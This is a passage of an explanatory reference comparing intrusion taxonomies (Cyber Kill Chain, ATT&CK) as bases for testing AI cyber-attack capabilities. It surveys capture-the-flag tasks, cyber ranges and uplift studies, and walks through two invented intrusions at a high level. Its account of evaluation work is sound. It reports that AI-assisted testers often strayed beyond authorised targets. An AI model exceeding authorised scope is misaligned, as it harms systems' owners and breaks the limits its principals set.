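# The Cyber Kill Chain, ATT&amp;CK and the Unified Kill Chain as bases for testing AI cyber capabilities

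## What an intrusion involves and what a capability test measures

An intrusion is an unauthorised entry into a computer network, together with what the attacker then does inside it. Network defenders usually describe intrusions by dividing them into parts. Three well-known schemes for doing so are the Cyber Kill Chain, which the defence contractor Lockheed Martin published in 2011; ATT&CK, which the US non-profit MITRE made public in 2015; and the Unified Kill Chain, which the security researcher Paul Pols proposed in 2017. All three were designed with human attackers in mind, for people who detect and investigate them. AI developers and government institutes now use the same schemes to divide what an AI system can do in an attack into parts that they can test one by one.

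### Two invented intrusions

Intrusion A begins with an email. An employee opens the attachment, which looks like an invoice, and it installs software that lets the attacker control the computer remotely. The attacker now has a foothold, or initial access to the network, and a channel for sending the computer instructions, which defenders call command and control. The attacker collects passwords from the computer, uses one to get into the company's file server, and copies customer records out. Moving between systems inside a network, as the attacker does here, is called lateral movement.

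In intrusion B, the attacker uses an employee's stolen password to log in through the company's ordinary remote-access page, opens the files that the employee is allowed to open, and copies the same customer records. The attacker installs nothing, and in the company's logs the activity may look like an employee working late.

The two intrusions end in the same loss but have little else in common. Intrusions like B are not unusual. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) says that 82% of detections in 2025 were malware-free, with attackers relying on valid credentials and trusted connections between services. That figure counts one security vendor's detections, not intrusions, but it suggests that a scheme built only around malicious software would miss a lot.

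Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on cases from its incident-response firm Mandiant, reports that attackers first got in through email phishing in 6% of cases in 2025, down from 14% a year earlier. Stolen credentials accounted for 9%, according to SecurityWeek's coverage of the same data. The most common way in, at 32%, was an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw, or vulnerability), and neither A nor B starts that way.

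### Four kinds of test

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) lists the usual ways of testing AI cyber capabilities: knowledge questions, capture-the-flag tasks, cyber ranges and studies of how much AI helps people, along with forecasts of what a model would change in practice. Rodriguez, Popa and their colleagues work at Google DeepMind, which develops AI and runs such tests itself.

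Knowledge questions take the least effort to run, and they are easy to score and repeat. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a collection of other benchmarks, includes about 10,000 multiple-choice questions from CyberMetric and another 2,500 on threat intelligence, the study of who attacks and how. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends such tests for early development and for noticing when a new version of a model has got worse, but warns that on their own they may not reflect the competence of a skilled attacker. A model could explain how the attacker in intrusion A collects passwords and still fail to do it on a live machine. Questions that a model cannot answer from memory are also hard to write, as Rodriguez and colleagues point out.

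A capture-the-flag task is a contained security puzzle in which the model receives a target with a weakness and has to find a hidden string, the flag. Scoring requires no judgement, which is much of why the format is popular. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, sorts such tasks into four levels of difficulty, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that this Anthropic model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, and that no model could complete any of them a year before. Scores have since neared the maximum elsewhere too. Irregular, a company that builds cyber tests, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's model solved 20 of 22 single-skill challenges at least once.

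The work of penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their own systems, shows most clearly what such a score leaves out. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Automation* that a capture-the-flag task has an explicit goal and an explicit sign of success. Penetration testers have to decide for themselves which leads to follow, when the evidence supports a finding, and whether the next step would exceed what the client has authorised.

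Cyber ranges go some way towards that. A range is a simulated network in which a model can safely attempt a multi-step attack. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI began building its own ranges because adapted public puzzles lacked realism and complexity and did not properly represent defensive monitoring. One of these ranges, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. However, the attack starts from initial network access, so it would not include the email in intrusion A or the password theft in intrusion B. The range also has no active defenders, and a model is not penalised for setting off alarms.

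AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route to compromise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The models had their safeguards switched off, faced no active defenders and, through a setup error, had some extra starting access. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the aim is to test whether a model can discover an attack path and exploit it without help. Evaluators can measure progress along a planted route by counting its known steps, but they need some other vocabulary to describe how far a model got on a route it found itself.

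Uplift studies compare how people perform with and without AI. For *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), researchers at Meta recruited 62 employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half technical people without that background. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different one with the search engine and Meta's Llama 3 405b model. The researchers recorded which of four phases each person completed and how quickly: network reconnaissance, identifying a possible vulnerability, exploiting it, and gaining higher privileges on the system. Since everyone had the model in the second hour, any improvement could have come from practice rather than from the AI.

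*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 157 participants, half of them with access to AI, were asked to complete three full attack chains. The differences in completion between the two groups were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, the estimated gain from AI access was 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Novices benefited most on the first questions of a chain, where the AI seems to have given them some basic skills or the motivation to carry on.

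That result was soon out of date. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and participants used the AI as a chatbot. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) then tested Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models run commands themselves, on the same challenges. With models current in April 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than US$20 in total.

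AI now clearly helps experienced security testers. Yu and colleagues put 40 testers in 20 matched pairs, gave one member of each pair AI, and gave everyone eight hours to test an identical network. Testers earned points for each security weakness they demonstrated, with more points for severe ones. The mean score was 65.95 with AI and 26.75 without. Thirteen of the 20 testers with AI got into the internal part of the network, compared with three of the 20 without it. However, the highest individual score went to a tester without AI, and 15 of the testers with AI strayed outside the authorised targets, compared with two of those without.

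### Why evaluators divide an intrusion

Yu and colleagues also ran their AI system without a human. It scored 76, above the average for assisted testers, but never gained a foothold on any internal machine. Separate results for the outer zone and the internal network show that it found many weaknesses in the outer zone and then got stuck. These results are far more useful than the total, which on its own would make the system look like a formidable attacker.

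A list of an intrusion's parts also makes missing tests easier to notice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that evaluators focus heavily on exploiting vulnerabilities and often overlook reconnaissance, evasion of detection and persistence (keeping access once it is gained).

The same paper looks for the weakest points in an attack, which it calls bottlenecks. These are stages that present significant hurdles to the attacker and therefore a good chance for the defender. Evidence that AI has made one difficult stage of an attack easy might lead a company to buy or change something, while a model's high score on a reverse-engineering puzzle gives it no particular reason to. Aguirre and colleagues likewise recommend measuring bottleneck tasks, where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

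How far one model trails another also depends on whether evaluators compare them on narrow tasks or on ranges. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, performed like Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, which put it four months behind the frontier. On ranges it only reached the level of Opus 4.5, nearly seven months behind. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. On one range, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Evaluators cannot tell from the record of its progress whether it lacked the skill for the next step or could no longer sustain a long plan.

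Evaluators can track progress without any categories. AISI also measures models by time horizon, the length of task they can complete, based on how long a human expert would take. The resulting trend line is inexact because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard. It also doesn't show which part of an intrusion has become easier.

### Five requirements for a capability taxonomy

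A capability taxonomy is a set of categories for sorting what an AI system can do, so that evaluators can test and report on each part. The five requirements below are this reference's own synthesis, based on the uses just described and on problems that evaluators report with their own tests. A scheme can fail to meet several of them and still work well for defenders.

1. It covers the whole intrusion. Every step of A and of B needs a place, including those where the attacker installs nothing. The four phases in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* stop at higher privileges, so they have no room for copying the customer records, or for logging in with a stolen password. Some omissions are deliberate. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, a taxonomy made for AI testing, excludes planning and orchestration (choosing, ordering and linking the steps of an attack) because these abilities are not unique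 to cybersecurity. Irregular accepts that weakness in them commonly holds AI systems back.

2. Its categories can be told apart. Two people looking at the same step should file it in the same place. Yu and colleagues had two experts sort 1,131 moments at which a human intervened in the AI's work, according to which of six activities was under way. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.75. That is respectable for six categories, and there is no guarantee that a scheme with many more would do as well. Reconnaissance is a good example of the trouble: Irregular observes that the goal is similar before and after a foothold, while the work involved is quite different.

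3. Evaluators can test each category alone. They need a starting point that they can set up and a sign of success that does not depend on the rest of the attack. To test the move to the file server in intrusion A, for example, an evaluator would hand the model a simulated computer already under its control and a working password. Results of this kind would help to explain a stall like GLM-5.2's.

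4. It shows which steps depend on which. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* uses attack trees, diagrams that record what must be true before each step can happen, and tests models on single tasks, on paths of several steps and on whole campaigns. Irregular says that models commonly do well on individual tasks and then fail when they have to put them in sequence. Even without that problem, separate scores can mislead. Suppose that a model succeeds at any step nine times in ten, has one try at each, and that the steps are otherwise independent. Counted as five steps (installing the software, opening the channel, collecting passwords, reaching the server, copying the records), intrusion A succeeds with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Intrusion B, counted as two, succeeds 81% of the time. The average score per step is 90% in both cases.

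5. It stays stable enough to compare results over time. AISI has 96 narrow tasks but used a fixed subset of 70 when it compared open and closed models, so that older results would still count. Individual tasks wear out anyway. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* notes that many benchmarks of specific cyber tasks are starting to saturate, meaning that the best models solve nearly everything in them, and evaluators then have to write harder ones. The categories have to outlast the tasks. Irregular's own taxonomy changed in April 2025, when the company added the discovery of known vulnerabilities as a separate skill and began numbering its versions, which at least lets a reader check whether two scores under the same heading cover the same skills.

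## The Cyber Kill Chain and its seven phases

The Cyber Kill Chain comes from *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns*, a 2011 paper by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of Lockheed Martin. The paper covers one kind of attacker, the advanced persistent threat, which is a well-resourced group that spends years trying to steal military, economic or proprietary secrets. Its examples include targeted emails that led the British and US governments to issue alerts in 2005, the theft of rocket designs from NASA, and intrusions at the US Departments of Defense, State and Commerce in 2007.

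The usual defences worked poorly against these groups. According to *Cybersecurity in practice* (Muller, 2024), security specialists had long assumed that viruses struck vulnerable machines at random, and so concentrated on patches, firewalls and antivirus software. Hutchins and colleagues object to two assumptions, that defenders should respond after a break-in and that a break-in results from a flaw they can fix. An espionage group will try again after the fix. Hutchins and colleagues propose using that persistence against the group, because a group that keeps coming back tends to reuse its tools, which defenders can learn to recognise.

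### A chain borrowed from military targeting

In US military doctrine, a kill chain has six steps: find (a suitable target), fix (its location), track (observe it), target (choose a weapon), engage (use the weapon) and assess (the effect). It is called a "chain" because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. The first five steps still appear in *JP 3-60* (2018), the US Department of Defense's targeting manual.

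A military kill chain describes the steps a force wants to complete against its target. Hutchins and colleagues instead describe an intruder's steps so that the defender can interrupt them. Earlier work on roadside bombs had similarly traced attacks from funding to execution to find places to intervene.

Cloppert had already described a six-stage version in *Security Intelligence*, an article for the security training organisation SANS. Securosis' *Network-based Threat Intelligence* dates the article to 2009. His version ended with exfiltration, the removal of stolen data. The 2011 paper makes installation a separate phase and broadens the last phase to "actions on objectives". Cloppert also allowed some phases to overlap and the early ones to change places. He considered how far the attacker had got more important than the order.

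### The seven definitions

A payload is the malicious content that an attacker sends to a target, and a remote-access trojan is malware that lets the attacker control a machine from elsewhere. The table summarises the paper's definitions and applies them to the two invented intrusions from the previous section, A (which began with a false invoice) and B (which began with a stolen password).

| Phase | What the attacker does | Intrusion A | Intrusion B |
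|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reconnaissance | Researches and selects targets, often from public websites | Finds the employee's address | Finds the company and its remote-access page |
| 2. Weaponization | Couples a remote-access trojan with an exploit in a deliverable payload | Prepares the false invoice | Nothing |
| 3. Delivery | Gets the payload to the target, usually by email, website or USB drive | Sends the email | Nothing |
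| 4. Exploitation | Triggers the code through a software flaw, a user or an automatic feature | Gets the employee to open the attachment | Nothing |
| 5. Installation | Places a trojan or backdoor on the system to keep access | Installs the remote-control software | Nothing |
| 6. Command and control | Opens a channel between the compromised system and an outside server | Connects to the software | Nothing |
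| 7. Actions on objectives | Steals data, damages data or systems, or moves to other systems | Collects passwords, reaches the file server, copies the records | Opens the files, copies the records |

Most of Intrusion B's column is empty because the definitions assume a payload. Hutchins and colleagues write that in an intrusion "the aggressor must develop a payload to breach a trusted boundary". Weaponization is the clearest case, since its definition includes both a trojan and an exploit. Exploitation can target "the users themselves", so tricking an employee into running a program counts even if the software has no flaw. But the phase still consists of triggering the intruder's code, so an employee reading out a password over the phone doesn't count.

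Lateral movement has no phase of its own. It appears only in the definition of the seventh phase, under which an intruder may want the first machine merely as a "hop point" to others. Cloppert's earlier version put it under command and control, as does Muller's 2024 description of the seven phases.

### Indicators and countermeasures

Analysts used the phases to organise evidence. Hutchins and colleagues call each piece of evidence an indicator and distinguish three types. An atomic indicator, such as an email address, loses its meaning if broken down further. Analysts derive a computed indicator from the data in an incident; a common example is a file's hash, a short string that identifies the file. A behavioural indicator combines several atomic and computed indicators to describe how an intruder operates. Analysts add the indicators they find to their detection tools, and later matches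 often lead them to more.

The paper then sets the seven phases against six actions a defender might take, drawn from US military doctrine on information operations: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. The resulting grid is called a courses-of-action matrix. In the exploitation row, monitoring software on a computer can detect an exploit, a patch can deny it, and data execution prevention, a memory protection, can disrupt it. In the delivery row, the matrix lists a "vigilant user" as a way to detect the attack. The paper fills in 22 of the 42 cells and leaves the destroy column empty. Defenders can use the empty cells to see where to consider spending money.

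If an alarm goes off at the command and control phase, the analyst can assume that the earlier phases succeeded, and has to work backwards through installation, exploitation and delivery to find out how. A company that cannot reconstruct the delivery is unlikely to block the next one. If a filter stops an email at delivery, the analyst works forwards instead, examining the attachment to see what it would have done. It may contain a new backdoor that could later arrive by a route the filter does not cover.

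The paper also uses the phases to score defences over time. In its example, one group makes three attempts over seven months. In December the defenders block delivery and discover a new exploit. In March the group reuses the exploit with different packaging and delivery. This gets past the earlier defences, but another mitigation stops it. By June the defenders have detections and mitigations at every phase from weaponization to command and control. The format is similar to that of an AI capability evaluation, except that it scores the defender.

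### Three emails in March 2009

The paper's case study follows three attempts to break into Lockheed Martin's own network. On 3 March 2009, five employees received an email about an American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) conference that appeared to come from a real employee of the institute. All five had received similar malicious emails before. The attached PDF exploited a flaw that Adobe had documented on 19 February but did not patch until 10 March. Opening it would have shown the user a harmless document while installing a backdoor that contacted an outside server through ordinary-looking web requests. The harmless document was an exact copy of one on the AIAA's website, from which the analysts learned something about the attacker's reconnaissance.

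Two more attempts followed, on 4 and 23 March.

| Phase | 3 March | 4 March | 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Five recipients; document from the AIAA site | New recipients; another document from the site | New recipients; unrelated presentation |
| Weaponization | Simple encryption of the hidden files | Same method and key | Same method, new key |
| Delivery | First sender and network address | Same sender, new network address | New sender, network address of 4 March |
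| Exploitation | Known, unpatched PDF flaw | Same flaw | Unknown PowerPoint flaw |
| Installation | Backdoor and installer | Identical | Identical |
| Command and control | One outside server | Same server | Same server |
| Actions on objectives | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

The third email looked nothing like the others. Its subject was "Celebrities Without Makeup", and it used a zero-day exploit, one that targets a flaw unknown to the vendor and defenders. Microsoft acknowledged the flaw ten days later and issued a patch on 12 May. A defence that depended on recognising the exploit would have failed, but the analysts spotted what the email had in common with the earlier attempts, and their company stopped it at delivery.

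The case study is good evidence that a defender can stop an attack that uses a new exploit by recognizing its other parts from earlier attempts. It is weaker evidence that the chain describes intrusions in general, because the paper selects only one group, all three attempts relied on emailed malware, and none reached the last phase. It also doesn't entirely support the paper's preference for early detection, because the parts that changed least were the installer, the backdoor and the server, which all belong to later phases. The paper argues, however, that a defender who watched only those parts would lose as soon as the attacker replaced them.

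### Does one mitigation stop the attack?

The paper's central claim is that an attacker must get through every phase to reach the objective, so "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary". Hutchins and colleagues conclude that attackers have no inherent advantage, contrary to what most people in the field believed. Lockheed Martin's security chief, Chandra McMahon, repeated the claim that year, saying that the attacker "has to be correct every step of the way" (interview summarised in IAPP's *In-depth on Incident Response*, 2011). On its current page, *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain*, the company still describes the steps as ones adversaries "must complete".

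The claim rests on multiplying the attacker's chances at each phase, as in the earlier odds for intrusions A and B. If the chance at any of the seven phases is zero, so is the chance of completing the chain. Imperfect defences also lower the odds when combined, since an attacker who gets through each phase 70% of the time completes all seven only about 8% of the time (0.7⁷).

This reasoning holds as long as every phase is necessary. But a company that blocks all malicious email reduces the chance of delivery to zero for intrusion A without affecting intrusion B. The product gives the probability of success along one route, and the attacker may have others, as Paul Pols later documented when he built the Unified Kill Chain. An attacker stopped by a mitigation can also try again, as the group in the case study did the next day.

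Lockheed Martin ran into this problem itself in the year the paper came out. Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013) reports that around May or June 2011 an intruder entered the company's network with a business partner's valid credentials, including the security token used to log in. "We almost missed it," said Steve Adegbite, the company's director of cybersecurity. Staff first took the intruder for a new colleague, then noticed attempts to extract data unrelated to the partner's work. Adegbite said that no information was lost and credited the kill chain. One layer of defence may have been enough, but it worked only in the seventh phase.

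The 2013 breach of the retailer Target, in which thieves took details of about 40 million payment cards, shows how analysts can fit a login with a stolen password into the kill chain. The attackers reportedly used credentials stolen from Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which its staff based on public reports, treats the malicious emails that the contractor probably received as weaponization and delivery. It also discusses Target's failure to require a second proof of identity at login under delivery. The seven phases can therefore cover an entry without malware if malware was used earlier and the analyst includes the attack on the other company.

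### The perimeter-and-malware criticism

*Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain* (Engel, 2014) argues that defenders can rely on few of the phases. The first three happen out of the defender's view, where the defender can't directly influence them. Exploitation matters only if the attacker uses an exploit, and installation only if there is malware. Command and control is relevant throughout an attack. That leaves the seventh phase, which can take months and involve thousands of small steps, while the first six take relatively little time. Engel concludes that the model encourages companies to guard their network's perimeter and neglect attackers who are already inside.

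Engel had a commercial reason to look inside the network, since his company, LightCyber, specialised in analysing behaviour there. He is also wrong to dismiss the first three phases. Lockheed Martin's analysts recovered traces of weaponization from the attachments and stopped the third email at delivery. He has a better case on reconnaissance, which Cloppert concedes in his own article often looks just like normal activity.

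The rest of the criticism is harder to answer, and others have made versions of it. In a 2013 talk about insider threats at the FBI, Patrick Reidy called the model excellent for external attacks but not quite right for insiders, who need no payload to get in. According to a commentary from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics professionals, the model leaves out what attackers can do after a break-in, when they gather more intelligence and can move freely between steps. Adegbite himself told Dark Reading that the approach, a multimillion-dollar investment at Lockheed Martin, only made sense for organisations likely to attract advanced persistent threats.

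### Malone's two extra chains

*Using an Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model to Increase Attack Resiliency*, a talk Sean Malone gave at the 2016 Black Hat security conference, is the most detailed attempt to fill the gap. Malone, a consultant who carried out simulated attacks for companies, keeps the original seven phases but treats them as an account of breaching the perimeter. He then adds two more chains. The internal chain covers how the attacker gets from the first machine to the target systems, and the target manipulation chain covers what the attacker does to those systems, such as redirecting a bank's queued payments. Malone gives a rough duration for each phase in the new chains.

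| Chain | Phase | Goal | Time required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Internal reconnaissance | Map the network and its weaknesses | 1 to 2+ weeks |
| Internal | Internal exploitation | Exploit weaknesses in internal systems | 2 days |
| Internal | Enterprise privilege escalation | Gain a high level of access | 1 to 3 days |
| Internal | Lateral movement | Reach restricted parts of the network | 4 hours |
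| Target manipulation | Target reconnaissance | Understand the specific target systems | 1 week to 3 months |
| Target manipulation | Target exploitation | Gain access to them | 1 hour |
| Target manipulation | Weaponization | Develop malware for them | 1 week to 3 months |
| Target manipulation | Installation | Deploy the malware | 1 hour |
| Target manipulation | Execution | Activate it | 1 second |

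The internal chain also has a fifth phase, target manipulation, which the second chain expands. The low-end time estimates add up to a little over 24 days, of which 21 are spent on weaponization and the two kinds of reconnaissance. Breaking into systems takes about three days. These are one consultant's estimates for human attackers in 2016, and the slides give no data to support them. They still suggest that much of the work is understanding an unfamiliar system, which tests that concentrate on exploits would miss.

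Malone's scheme also has problems. Weaponization and installation each appear twice, and preparing a false invoice has little in common with spending three months on malware for an electricity meter, though both count as weaponization. The second chain is designed for sabotage and fraud, so an attacker who only wants to copy customer records, as in both invented intrusions, can skip most of it. Malone seems to have had doubts about arranging the phases in a straight line, since the slides also offer a spiral and a tree.

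### What the seven phases offer an evaluator

The seven phases fit easily into a table of results, and their order gives a rough measure of progress. Cloppert wanted to know how far an attacker had got, and an evaluator wants to know the same about a model. Several phases also have a natural test. For command and control, an evaluator can supply a compromised machine and check whether the model opens a working channel. Google DeepMind has built a set of tests on these seven phases.

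Some skills that matter for AI, such as finding a new software flaw, are hard to assign to a phase, though. The paper defines weaponization as coupling a trojan with an exploit, typically with an automated tool, but does not say where the exploit comes from. Securosis puts the research needed to find exploits under weaponization, while Muller puts the search for a target's vulnerabilities under reconnaissance. Evaluators who followed different accounts could credit similar work to different phases.

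The last phase causes the most trouble because it covers very different actions. *When Failure Is Not an Option* (Pietras, 2015), a presentation by a Lockheed Martin vice president, lists five things that an attacker may do in it: take user credentials, move laterally as an authenticated user, package and remove data, destroy systems, and modify data. A model could be good at one of these and bad at another. Much of AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, which starts after the break-in, would also fall into this phase. GLM-5.2 and Claude Mythos Preview could therefore both be recorded as reaching phase seven, even though GLM-5.2 stalled partway through the range and Claude Mythos Preview finished it.

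## ATT&amp;CK as a catalogue of observed attacker behaviour

ATT&CK first covered what an attacker does once inside a network, which the Cyber Kill Chain compresses into its last phase. In 2010 MITRE set up a research project, FMX, that let staff install monitoring tools on a live section of MITRE's own network. Periodically, one team attacked that section by copying the behaviour of known groups, while another team searched the data for traces of the attack. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018, revised March 2020), a paper on the catalogue's design, gives the project's main measure of success as a question: "How well are we doing at detecting documented adversary behavior?"

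Both teams needed the same list of behaviours to answer it. MITRE wrote the first version in September 2013, for Windows networks only, and published it in May 2015 with 96 techniques under nine tactics. ATT&CK was therefore a testing tool from the start, though MITRE used it to test defences.

The catalogue has grown a great deal since then. MITRE released version 20 on 13 October 2026. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month, ATT&CK for Enterprise, which covers company networks and cloud services, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. Mobile devices and industrial control systems have separate lists, with 12 tactics each.

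### Tactics, techniques and procedures

A tactic is the attacker's immediate goal, and a technique is a method of reaching it. Credential Access, for example, is the tactic of stealing account names and passwords. One technique under it is OS Credential Dumping, in which the attacker extracts passwords that the operating system has stored. Its sub-techniques differ in where the system stores the passwords. Many techniques have no sub-techniques, and each sub-technique belongs to a single technique.

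A procedure is what a particular attacker did. Strom and colleagues give the example of APT28, a hacking group, using the Windows scripting tool PowerShell to get inside a running process and copy passwords from its memory. This procedure falls under three entries in the catalogue, which cover PowerShell, inserting code into another program's process, and the area of memory that held the passwords. Each entry lists recorded procedures with their sources, and ways to detect and prevent the behaviour.

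The procedure is the level of ATT&CK closest to a test task, because both involve one target and one configuration. A model that extracts passwords in one way from one version of Windows may fail with another method or version. Strom and colleagues similarly argue that defenders should not expect to detect every procedure of even one technique, because attackers keep finding new procedures and defenders cannot know all of them in advance.

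A case study in *Blog Posts*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, examined 144 detection rules and concluded that their ATT&CK labels did not show how deep or how good the coverage was. An evaluator who marks a technique as "achieved" after a model succeeds at one task would likewise not know how much of the technique the model can carry out, or how well.

### The fifteen tactics

MITRE displays the catalogue as a matrix, with a column for each tactic and its techniques listed underneath. The table shortens MITRE's one-sentence definition of each tactic and applies it to the two invented intrusions, A (the false invoice) and B (the stolen password).

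| Tactic | The attacker's goal | Intrusion A | Intrusion B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning | Finds the employee's address | Finds the remote-access page |
| Resource Development | Establish resources for the operation | Prepares the invoice and the software | Perhaps buys the password |
| Initial Access | Get into the network | Sends the email | Logs in with the password |
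| Execution | Run malicious code | Gets the employee to open the attachment | Nothing |
| Persistence | Keep the foothold | Installs the remote-control software | Can log in again with the password |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher-level permissions | Nothing | Nothing |
| Stealth | Hide, or make actions look normal | Disguises the software as an invoice | Looks like an employee working late |
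| Defense Impairment | Break security tools so that defenders cannot see or trust what is happening | Nothing | Nothing |
| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords | Collects passwords from the computer | Nothing |
| Discovery | Learn about the environment | Finds the file server | Finds the customer records |
| Lateral Movement | Move through the environment | Logs in to the file server | Nothing |
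| Collection | Gather data relevant to the goal | Gathers the customer records | Opens the customer records |
| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised systems to control them | Sends instructions to the software | Nothing |
| Exfiltration | Steal data | Copies the records out | Copies the records out |
| Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data | Nothing | Nothing |

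Intrusion B matches only two of the Cyber Kill Chain's seven phases, but it matches eight of these tactics if the attacker did buy the password. Only Execution requires malicious code by definition.

The table lists the tactics in the order MITRE prints them, but an attacker need not follow that order. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the tactics as "unordered" and adds that they may not all occur in one intrusion, because an attacker's goals change along the way. For example, an attacker might explore the network, steal a password, move to another machine and start exploring again.

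A technique can also belong to more than one tactic, since MITRE treats tactics as tags. When Strom and colleagues wrote, inserting code into another program's process counted as both Defense Evasion, because it hides the code, and Privilege Escalation, because the code may gain that program's permissions. Similarly, a single login in intrusion B lets the attacker in, gives them a way back and attracts little attention.

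The same action can get different tags depending on its purpose. An attacker who deletes a file to remove evidence is avoiding detection, while one who deletes it to harm the company is pursuing Impact. This is manageable when the evaluator sets a task with a stated goal. On a cyber range where the model chooses its own route, someone has to infer from the record why it deleted the file, and two people reading the same record could tag the deletion differently.

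Another difficulty is that Strom and colleagues tell analysts to apply several techniques to one behaviour where they fit. For example, command-and-control traffic sent as web traffic through an unusual port gets one label for the web traffic and another for the port. An evaluator who adds up the labels would credit the model with two achievements for one connection.

The matrix gives little information about how steps depend on one another. In the 2020 design, an entry could list the permissions an attacker needs for a technique and, for Privilege Escalation, the permissions gained. An evaluator can use that information to set up a single task, but has to supply the sequence of steps to test whether a model can link ten techniques into an attack.

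### How a behaviour gets in

MITRE bases ATT&CK mainly on public reports of real intrusions, especially those by the advanced persistent threats that also concerned Lockheed Martin. Its editors also draw on conference talks, malware samples, blogs and social media. They judge a source by its record, its method and whether others corroborate it, and they check it for spelling mistakes. They do not accept leaked or classified material as threat intelligence.

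The rule is looser than "observed behaviour" might suggest. Strom and colleagues distinguish four levels of evidence:

- **Reported:** public sources describe attackers using the behaviour.
- **Reported, non-public:** the behaviour is public knowledge, but the evidence that attackers use it is not.
- **Underreported:** attackers probably use it, but sensitivities about sources make this hard to document.
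- **Unreported:** no source describes attackers using it, though researchers may have published the method.

MITRE can include behaviour from the last two levels at its discretion. This makes sense because attackers often adopt published methods quickly, and a catalogue that added methods only after attackers had used them would be less useful to defenders. But readers still have to check a technique's ATT&CK entry to learn whether any attacker has used it.

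A behaviour that attackers are known to use may still not get its own entry. ATT&CK's editors compare it with existing techniques by what it achieves, how it works, who uses it, what it requires, and how defenders can detect and prevent it. Strom and colleagues give two examples. Process Injection, which hides code inside another program, is a separate technique because it differs enough from related methods and many groups use it. SQL injection, in which an attacker gets commands to a website's database through badly secured input, is very common, but MITRE includes it in Exploit Public-Facing Application because defenders detect and prevent its many variants in broadly similar ways.

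Grouping several methods under one ATT&CK technique is sensible for defenders, who would otherwise have several entries leading to the same advice, but it is less helpful for measuring skill. A model that can exploit only one simple database flaw and a model that can break into many kinds of exposed server could both be credited with Exploit Public-Facing Application.

### What the reports leave out

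Strom and colleagues acknowledge that "the vast majority of incidents discovered are not reported publicly". They also say there are fewer reports of persistent threats against Linux and Mac systems than against Windows, so the editors sometimes accept evidence about other attackers. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, MITRE still asks for contributions, particularly on Mac and Linux.

ATT&CK is also biased towards advanced groups. It includes some financially motivated attackers, but a small-time criminal who uses an unremarkable method is less likely to be the subject of a detailed report. Data on how often attackers use each technique omits intrusions that nobody noticed. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which collects such data from security companies, says that getting it directly from vendors also introduces biases, which using a diverse set of providers only partly corrects.

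A test suite with one task for every technique would inherit the catalogue's gaps. It would cover Windows better than Linux and would tend to omit behaviour that nobody has reported. Evaluators can address the first gap by writing more Linux tasks, but they cannot fix the second by working through the catalogue more thoroughly.

The second problem matters more for AI than for human attackers. According to Strom and colleagues, ATT&CK's link to real incidents excludes theoretical techniques that defenders are unlikely to see "due to difficulty of use or low utility". But difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for a model. A model may, for example, have no difficulty reading 50,000 configuration files to find one useful mistake. If AI makes an impractical method practical, evaluators who test only catalogued behaviour could miss the change until attackers have begun to exploit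 it.

ATT&CK can also be slow to add new entries. In April 2026 MITRE added a technique for using public AI services to research targets. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques: Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* shows that one of the technique's two sources was a Microsoft report from February 2024. Version 20 has since added more AI-related techniques.

Despite these limits, ATT&CK is still a useful source of test ideas. If a technique has many recorded procedures, real attackers have found it useful, which can't be said of some capture-the-flag puzzles. But it would be a mistake to report the share of the 227 techniques that a model can perform as a share of all possible attacks. Strom and colleagues warn defenders against treating the catalogue as a checklist, and point to two other MITRE projects, CAPEC and CWE, for fuller lists of ways to attack software.

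### How the tactics changed

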